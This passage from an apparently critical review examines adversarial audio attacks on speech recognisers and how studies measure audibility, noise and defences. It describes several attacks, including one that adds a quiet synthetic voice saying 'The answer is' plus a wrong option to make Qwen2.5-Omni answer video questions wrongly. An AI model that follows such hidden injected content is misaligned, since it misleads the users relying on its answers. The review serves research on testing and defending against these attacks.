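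The abstract states that none of the "target transcriptions were audible to human listeners". This is fair for the hidden words, but not for the noise that carried them. Schönherr and colleagues point out that a victim would not normally have the original for comparison, but this affects plausibility rather than audibility.

The transcription and quality tests had different numbers of participants, so differences between the groups may have affected the comparison. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* avoided this problem by using the same listeners for both of its tests.

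### The Kenansville telephone test

*Hear “No Evil”, See “Kenansville”* (2019) describes an attack for use by people whose calls a government transcribes automatically. The attack splits the sound into components, such as individual frequencies, removes the weakest ones and rebuilds the audio from the rest. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, who designed it, suspected that recognisers rely on these faint components while people do not. In one example, the attack made a recogniser transcribe "I am really sorry to hear that" as "I am relief for you to hear that".

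To test human understanding, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and played them a recorded conversation of about a minute over an automated phone call. They had altered parts of the recording without telling the workers. Of the 89 people recruited, 61 completed the study properly. Playing the audio by telephone was sensible because the attack would take place over the phone. But the altered and unaltered parts contained different words, so one part may have been harder to transcribe than the other.

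Accuracy was 0.98 for the unaltered parts and 0.90 for the altered ones. The difference had a p-value of 0.024, meaning that if the alteration had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2.4% of the time. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues called this "not significant" because they had set their threshold at 0.01 when planning the study. It would be significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05.

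The reported averages and test result are consistent with 60 of the 61 people getting the unaltered part right and 55 getting the altered part right. Five people would then have failed only on the altered part, and nobody only on the unaltered part. A test better suited to such yes-or-no data gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is weak evidence of a real difference. The results are equally weak evidence of no difference, because they are compatible with a rise in errors of about 1 to 15 percentage points.

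For altered speech, a table in the paper lists 56 of 61 transcriptions as correct for the male speaker and all 61 for the female speaker, which would make the average 0.96 instead of 0.90. Either figure supports the claim that most people could still understand the call.

The abstract goes further and reports no significant difference in "human perception of regular and perturbed audio". The study can't support that, because people transcribed the call but never compared the two kinds of audio. The researchers listened to some altered clips themselves and noticed no drop in quality. However, when Chen and colleagues later used Kenansville against systems that identify speakers, its PESQ score was the lowest of the four compared earlier.

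### Attacks on current recognisers

*Beyond Waveform Robustness*, described earlier, shows much more clearly that a recent recogniser can fail on speech that people still mostly understand. The attack raised the WER of the small version of Whisper by almost 71 points. It raised the volunteers' WER by at most 5.47 points, even assuming they would have made no mistakes on the originals. The volunteers also compared altered clips with originals, which rightly keeps the evidence on audibility separate from the evidence on understanding.

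Clarity ratings are a weaker substitute for transcripts. Listeners in *GhostWord* nearly always rated the altered word clear or understandable, but they had just seen it in a short list, and the researchers had told them where in the clip it occurred. Someone who has just read "harbour" will find a noisy "harbour" easier to recognise. Listeners who transcribed the whole sentence without seeing the list might have missed the word more often.

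### A voice added to videos

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) compares the failures of a model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with what people notice when a synthetic voice is added to videos at several volumes. The model answers multiple-choice questions, and the voice says "The answer is" followed by a wrong option. The attack succeeds if the model chooses that option.

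Sixteen people watched videos and said whether someone seemed to have added a voice, and how many of its words they understood. They gave 180 ratings of 30 videos, which were either unchanged or had the voice added at one of seven volumes. The researchers tested the model on 1,385 questions about other videos. Four of the volumes show the pattern:

| Volume | People noticed the voice | People understood every word | Attack success | Rise over the muted voice |
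|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | not applicable | not applicable | 18.3% | |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 34.8% | no rate given | 25.1% | 6.8 |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% | 14.0 |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% | 36.4 |

The 18.3% with the voice muted comes from ordinary mistakes, since the model sometimes picks the attacker's option anyway.

Across these four volumes, the share of ratings in which people noticed the voice correlates with attack success at about 0.95. Both rise with volume because a louder voice is easier for people and the model to pick up. At volume 0.05, participants missed the voice in 77.3% of ratings, but the attack still succeeded more often than with the voice muted, so the correlation doesn't show that the attack needs people to hear the voice.

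That low-volume effect is small. A rise of 3.6 percentage points is about 50 extra successes in 1,385 questions, and a tenth of the rise at volume 2. It is probably real, since the researchers asked the same questions with the voice muted and audible, and a net change of 50 would be unusual by chance. But most of the attack's effect comes at volumes where nearly everyone notices the voice. The paper's introduction mentions a success rate of 25.1% for attacks that most people don't perceive, which is the rate at volume 0.1, where people noticed the voice in more than a third of ratings.

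The human percentages are also rough. They are consistent with 22 or 23 ratings at each volume, so the 22.7% at volume 0.05 is probably five ratings out of 22, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 43%. Some participants may also have reported an added voice in unchanged videos. The study included such videos, but the paper's text doesn't give this false-alarm rate. If it was 15%, the corrected rate at volume 0.05 would be only 9%.

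As a control for the model, Chen and Ghadiyaram replaced the misleading sentence with random noise or unrelated speech. The attack's success rate was then 16% to 17%, about the same as with the original soundtrack, so the model was responding to what the voice said and not merely to extra sound. PandaGPT, which recognises speech poorly, hardly responded to the misleading sentence. It would be strange to count this resistance as robustness, because it came from understanding less.

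Participants reported whether they noticed the voice, but nobody asked them the multiple-choice questions with and without it, so the results can't show how much more easily the voice misleads the model than it misleads people. At volume 2, a person would clearly hear the false answer and might believe it or choose to ignore it.

They also can't show whether the attack worked on the videos in which people missed the voice, because the participants and the model received different videos. At volume 0.05, the rise of 3.6 points is much smaller than the 22.7% of ratings in which people noticed the voice, so all the extra successes could have come from quiet videos, where the voice stood out to people as well. If the researchers tested the model on the videos that people had rated, they could count its extra errors separately for the videos in which nobody noticed the voice.

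## Noisy recordings and synthetic speech as test material

The recording an attack starts from affects both the error rate and what people hear. Background noise causes recognition errors even without an attack, and it can also mask a perturbation. Synthetic speech may have completely silent pauses, where nothing masks the perturbation. Two studies that use different recordings can therefore run the same attack at the same relative loudness and get different success rates and answers from listeners.

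### What the usual recordings contain

Neekhara and colleagues took their recordings from Common Voice. As Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Common Voice*, volunteers use a website or phone app to record themselves reading displayed sentences. Other volunteers listen to the clips and vote on whether each one matches its sentence. Two votes in favour make a clip valid, and only valid clips go into the official training and test sets. By mid-2019, volunteers had validated 780 of the 1,087 hours of English.

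Common Voice volunteers vote on a clip's words rather than its sound quality, so a clip with a television in the background can pass. *Bengali Common Voice Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) reports a spot check of 720 validated and unvalidated clips, which found 32 muffled clips, three with loud background noise and five with no speech. The check covers only one language, but it suggests that loud noise is rarer in volunteers' recordings than one might expect. It doesn't show how many clips contain a faint hum, which might be enough to mask a faint perturbation. Researchers who want to know how noise affects an attack therefore need to measure the noise in each clip.

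Common Voice distributes its clips as MP3 files, and this format can affect an attack. Andronic (2020), in *MP3 Compression as a Means to Improve Robustness against Adversarial Noise*, attacked a recogniser built with the ESPnet toolkit. The recordings came from VoxForge, another volunteer collection, which has no validation step according to Ardila and colleagues. Converting the attacked recordings to MP3 reduced the recogniser's errors, but converting recordings with ordinary added noise, such as white noise or a babble of voices, increased them. Saving every test file as MP3 could therefore make an attack look weaker and its matched-noise control look stronger.

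Audiobooks are the other common source. LibriSpeech has about 1,000 hours of them, and LJ Speech has 13,100 short passages read by one person. *TransferBreaker* describes audiobook speech as having fewer speakers and cleaner sound than Common Voice. The transcripts still need checking. In *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech*, Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023) discarded 3,175 of the LJ Speech recordings, nearly a quarter, for faults such as unclear audio or mismatched transcripts.

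Speech Commands contains one-second clips of single words. A network that sorts these clips into a dozen classes outputs a label that is either right or wrong, not a transcript, so researchers can't compute a useful CER. The near-silence around each word can also make a steady perturbation easier to hear, as Vadillo and Santana's results for quiet clips suggest.

Studio recordings contain little noise, so researchers can add as much as they want. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* used audiobook readings and VCTK, a studio corpus, and added background noise at levels from loud to 70 decibels below the speech, with and without echo. The paper's attacks on noise-removal software worked about equally well across these conditions.

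### Errors from before the attack

Suppose a man records the sentence "call me after six" twice, once in a quiet room and once beside a busy road. The recogniser transcribes the quiet recording correctly but makes five errors in the noisy one. An attacker then adds to each recording a perturbation that causes four errors in the last two words.

| | Quiet recording | Noisy recording |
|---|---|---|
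| Clean output | call me after six | fold us after six |
| Output after the attack | call me later tim | fold us later tim |
| CER before the attack, against the true transcript | 0 | 5/17 ≈ 0.29 |
| CER after the attack, against the true transcript | 4/17 ≈ 0.24 | 9/17 ≈ 0.53 |
| Increase in CER | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| CER after the attack, against the clean output | 4/17 ≈ 0.24 | 4/17 ≈ 0.24 |

If success means a CER above 0.5 against the true transcript, the attack fails on the quiet recording and succeeds on the noisy one. But the perturbation added four errors to each, and road noise caused the other five in the noisy recording. Subtracting the errors that were there before the attack gives 0.24 for each recording, so both attacks fail. Comparing the output with the output for the same recording without the perturbation, as Neekhara and colleagues did, gives the same result.

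These corrections remove the errors the recogniser had already made, but noise can also lower the probability it gives to words it still gets right. Suppose it gives "six" a probability of 90% in the quiet recording and 45% in the noisy one. A smaller perturbation may then be enough to change the word in the noisy recording. The perturbation does cause the extra errors, but they don't show that the attack would work as well on clear speech.

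With very noisy recordings, an attack may only replace one nonsensical transcript with another, so subtraction can hide the damage, as it did when "night" became "fight" in the earlier example.

One remedy is to test only recordings that the recogniser transcribes correctly before the attack. This makes the error rates easier to interpret but tends to remove the noisiest recordings, which might have hidden the perturbation best. Any listening test should then use the same clips, because the discarded ones could make the attack seem harder to hear.

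How much this matters depends on the recogniser. In 2019, Ardila and colleagues adapted DeepSpeech to twelve languages in Common Voice, and even the best version for each language had a CER of between 15% and 44%. Some of those languages had very little training data, so noise was only one possible cause. *TransferBreaker* fine-tuned Whisper on Polish, and that version had a CER of 2.7% on clean Common Voice recordings. The error rate of the noisy recording in the example would be ordinary for some of the DeepSpeech models but unusual for this Whisper model.

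### The same perturbation over a fan and in silence

Suppose a woman records a sentence with a fan running beside her, and a researcher generates the same sentence with a speech synthesiser. On the whole-number scale used earlier, both clips peak at 10,000, and the speech in each has a root mean square of 1,500. The fan noise has a root mean square of 450, while the pauses in the synthetic clip contain only zeros. The researcher adds the same steady hiss to both clips, with a peak of 250 and a root mean square of 144. In the table, the speech plays at 60 decibels.

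| | Recording with a fan | Synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Relative loudness of the hiss | −32.0 dB | −32.0 dB |
| SNR | 20.7 dB | 20.3 dB |
| Level in the pauses before the attack | 49.5 dB | no sound |
| Level in the pauses after the attack | 50.0 dB | 39.7 dB |

The hiss makes the pauses in the woman's recording about 0.4 decibels louder, which few listeners would notice. In the synthetic clip, it fills silent pauses at about 10 decibels above the level of a quiet room. A listener in an ABX test could probably pick out the altered synthetic clip every time, although neither the relative loudness nor the SNR reflects this.

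Fan noise in a recording covers a hissing perturbation only if the noise has enough energy at the same frequencies. People might clearly hear a high whistle of the same power as the hiss above a low hum. Intermittent noise, such as passing cars, also gives less cover because the perturbation can become audible between cars.

Heard on its own, the altered synthetic clip might sound plausible, because a faint hiss could make the voice seem to come from a real room.

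Some measures do react to pauses. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, used the segmental SNR, which compares the energy of the recording x and the perturbation δ in each of M short frames and then averages the results:

SNR_seg = (10/M) Σ log₁₀(Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ²)

The inner sums cover the samples in one frame, and the outer sum covers the frames. In the pauses of the woman's recording, each frame gives about 10 decibels. In the synthetic pauses, the recording has no energy, so the logarithm is minus infinity and the average is useless. A program can avoid this by skipping silent frames, but that leaves out the moments when people would hear the hiss best.

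Tests with computed masking thresholds also suggest that background noise helps an attacker. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* reports that stricter thresholds weakened the attacks mainly when there was little background noise. The paper's tests of universal perturbations used the same background noise across different sentences. The researchers considered this the best case for the attacker because the shared noise could hide the perturbation.

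The same researchers also found that adding white noise to finished attacks partly restored the output of the noise-removal software. This protection was useful only when the added noise was loud enough to harm normal performance too. A perturbation computed for a quiet recording may therefore become harder to hear in a noisy room and also stop working there.

None of the listening tests described so far measures how the type of source recording affects how audible a perturbation is. Vadillo and Santana compared recordings by level. The audio professionals in the later ABX test heard clips with background noise 30 or 50 decibels below the speech, but the reported average combines the two noise levels. Neither study compared human speech with synthetic speech.

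A direct test could use one universal perturbation and the same sentences in three versions: a human reading in silence, the same reading with fan noise, and a synthetic reading. If listeners were right 55% of the time with one version and 75% with another, researchers would need about 90 independent answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to run the recogniser on every clip, because a version that makes the perturbation hard to hear might also change how often the attack succeeds.

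### What synthetic speech offers and what it costs

With a speech synthesiser, a researcher can repeat any sentence from a known script in the same voice. The researcher can change one word, or add a measured amount of noise, and keep everything else the same. This would be difficult with human volunteers, who never read a sentence exactly the same way twice.

But the script isn't always what a listener would hear. Lau and colleagues describe a synthesiser that pronounced the "r" in "officers" too weakly, so recognisers wrote "offices". Scoring against the script counts this as a recogniser error, but people might write "offices" too, in which case the script would be the wrong reference. Checking a sample of unaltered clips with listeners would reveal such cases.

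Lau and colleagues tested five recognisers on the same sentences in human and synthetic voices. The recognisers' average WER was 0.10 on the human recordings and 0.27 on the synthetic ones. The gap was much smaller in some cases. On sentences from LJ Speech, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 0.078 with the human reader and 0.08 with Google's synthesiser.

They also counted "false alarms", in which the recogniser under test transcribes the human recording correctly but makes an error on the synthetic version. At least one other recogniser must also fail on the synthetic version, which makes it more likely that the synthetic voice caused the error. The next table combines the counts for all five recognisers and both collections of sentences. Five of the researchers rated the quality of ten clips from each synthesiser on a scale from 1 to 5.

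| Synthesiser | Average quality rating | False alarms, as a share of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.6 | 17% |
| GlowTTS | 4.6 | 24% |
| Festival | 2.2 | 28% |
| Espeak | 1.6 | 32% |

The synthesisers with better ratings caused fewer false alarms, but GlowTTS caused about 40% more than Google's synthesiser, which has the same average rating. The ratings come from a few people who knew the purpose of the study.

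Judging by the counts, these rates are shares of all tests, although the study's introduction describes them as shares of failed tests. DeepSpeech, for example, had 18,230 false alarms in 87,700 tests, or 20.8%. As a share of failed tests, the rate would be higher. Vosk had so much trouble with the human recordings from LibriSpeech that its low number of false alarms there is weak evidence about the synthetic voices.

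All of these synthesisers date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may sound better. Listeners in the study by Wilbrand Peña and colleagues, for instance, rated synthetic speech highly even after an attack. But a high rating from listeners doesn't guarantee that a recogniser will process a synthetic voice as it would a human one.

Lau and colleagues didn't test any attacks, but their method would suit an attack study. A correct transcript of the unaltered synthetic clip shows that the recogniser can handle the voice. A perturbation that works on that clip may still fail on a person's voice, since the recogniser may assign lower confidence to synthetic words even when it transcribes them correctly. Adding the same perturbation to a human reading of the sentence would test this.

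Synthetic speech can bias a listening test in either direction. Its silent pauses make a perturbation easier to hear, while a buzzing or metallic voice may mask one during the words. If listeners hear only one clip and have to say whether it contains noise, they may report the buzz in unaltered clips as noise. The false-alarm rate for human recordings would then be the wrong baseline.

Another limitation is that synthetic speech tends to vary less than human speech in pitch, loudness and timing, as Lau and colleagues point out. A thousand sentences in one synthetic voice provide many different words but only one speaker. If that voice happens to be easy to attack or to hide the perturbation well, more sentences won't reveal the problem.

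Lau and colleagues converted their audio to 8 bits per sample, which leaves 256 possible levels instead of the 65,536 in 16-bit audio. On the 16-bit scale, neighbouring levels are then 256 apart. If the conversion rounds each sample to the nearest level, a perturbation that never exceeds 100 disappears from silent pauses. This did not harm their study, which included no attacks, but in an attack study it could remove the part of the perturbation that people would hear most easily.

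### Training recognisers on noisy speech

Training a recogniser on noisy speech usually helps it transcribe noisy speech. Pizzi and colleagues studied whether such training also protects against attacks. They trained three versions each of four kinds of recogniser on 100 hours of LibriSpeech. The first version used the original recordings, the second also used slightly faster and slower copies, and the third used copies with background noise, echo and changed speed.

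They then attacked every version with Carlini and Wagner's method, using 300 recordings and a new perturbation for each. An attack counted as a success only if the output matched the attacker's sentence exactly. The table compares training without added copies to training with noise, and leaves out the versions trained only with changes in speed.

| Recogniser and training | WER, clean speech | WER, noisy speech | Attack success | Relative loudness |
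|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, no added copies | 3.1% | 5.4% | 100% | −35.4 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, with noise | 3.0% | 5.1% | 100% | −35.4 dB |
| Seq2seq 1, no added copies | 8.2% | 19.5% | 88.3% | −27.2 dB |
| Seq2seq 1, with noise | 8.6% | 11.5% | 74.0% | −23.9 dB |
| Seq2seq 2, no added copies | 9.2% | 21.1% | 98.3% | −42.0 dB |
| Seq2seq 2, with noise | 10.0% | 14.4% | 96.0% | −37.7 dB |
| Transformer, no added copies | 9.9% | 19.9% | 100% | −56.3 dB |
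| Transformer, with noise | 8.5% | 18.9% | 100% | −54.9 dB |

Training with noise lowered the first seq2seq recogniser's WER on ordinary noisy speech from 19.5% to 11.5%. That training could not change how easily people hear the noise in the test recordings.

Training with noise made both seq2seq recognisers harder to attack. The attack's success rate on the first fell by 14 percentage points, too large a drop for the choice of 300 recordings to explain. The drop on the second was only 2.3 points and could be chance, but the attack needed a perturbation about 4 decibels louder. The other two recognisers gained little from training with noise, either on noisy speech or against the attack. The wav2vec 2.0 recogniser started from a model trained on a great deal of speech, and Pizzi and colleagues think this earlier training probably included noise.

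Pizzi and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that noise training improves robustness "across the board". For wav2vec 2.0, training with only changes in speed forced the attacker to use a perturbation almost 6 decibels louder, while training with the full mixture made no difference. This contradicts their statement that changes in speed alone helped less than the full mixture. Each result comes from a single trained version, so some differences may be due to chance in the training.

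The louder perturbations needed against the seq2seq recognisers may be easier to hear, but Pizzi and colleagues ran no listening test. Any such effect also depends on the attacker computing a new perturbation for each recogniser. If the attacker reuses an old file, the recogniser's training can change the transcript but not the sound.

More recent results from *TransferBreaker* suggest that, conversely, training against attacks can make recognisers more tolerant of ordinary noise. The paper compares recognisers with and without its defence on Polish recordings with babble added at an SNR of 15 decibels.

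| Recogniser | Training | WER, clean speech | WER, with babble | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, medium | ordinary | 9.6% | 12.9% | 3.3 |
| Whisper, medium | with the defence | 12.0% | 13.2% | 1.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | ordinary | 12.2% | 22.6% | 10.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | with the defence | 16.8% | 20.7% | 3.9 |

For Whisper, as with the roadside recording, which version did better depends on the measure. The defended version made slightly more errors in the babble, but its error rate increased less because it had been worse on clean speech. For wav2vec 2.0, the defended version did better by both measures, although its advantage looks much larger when measured by the increase than by the error rate in babble.

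Methods for handling ordinary noise don't always stop an attack. The researchers also put CleanUNet, a network that removes background noise, in front of a Whisper model fine-tuned on Polish. This lowered the model's CER on attacked recordings from 46.0% to 33.8%, a much smaller improvement than the paper's own defence produced.
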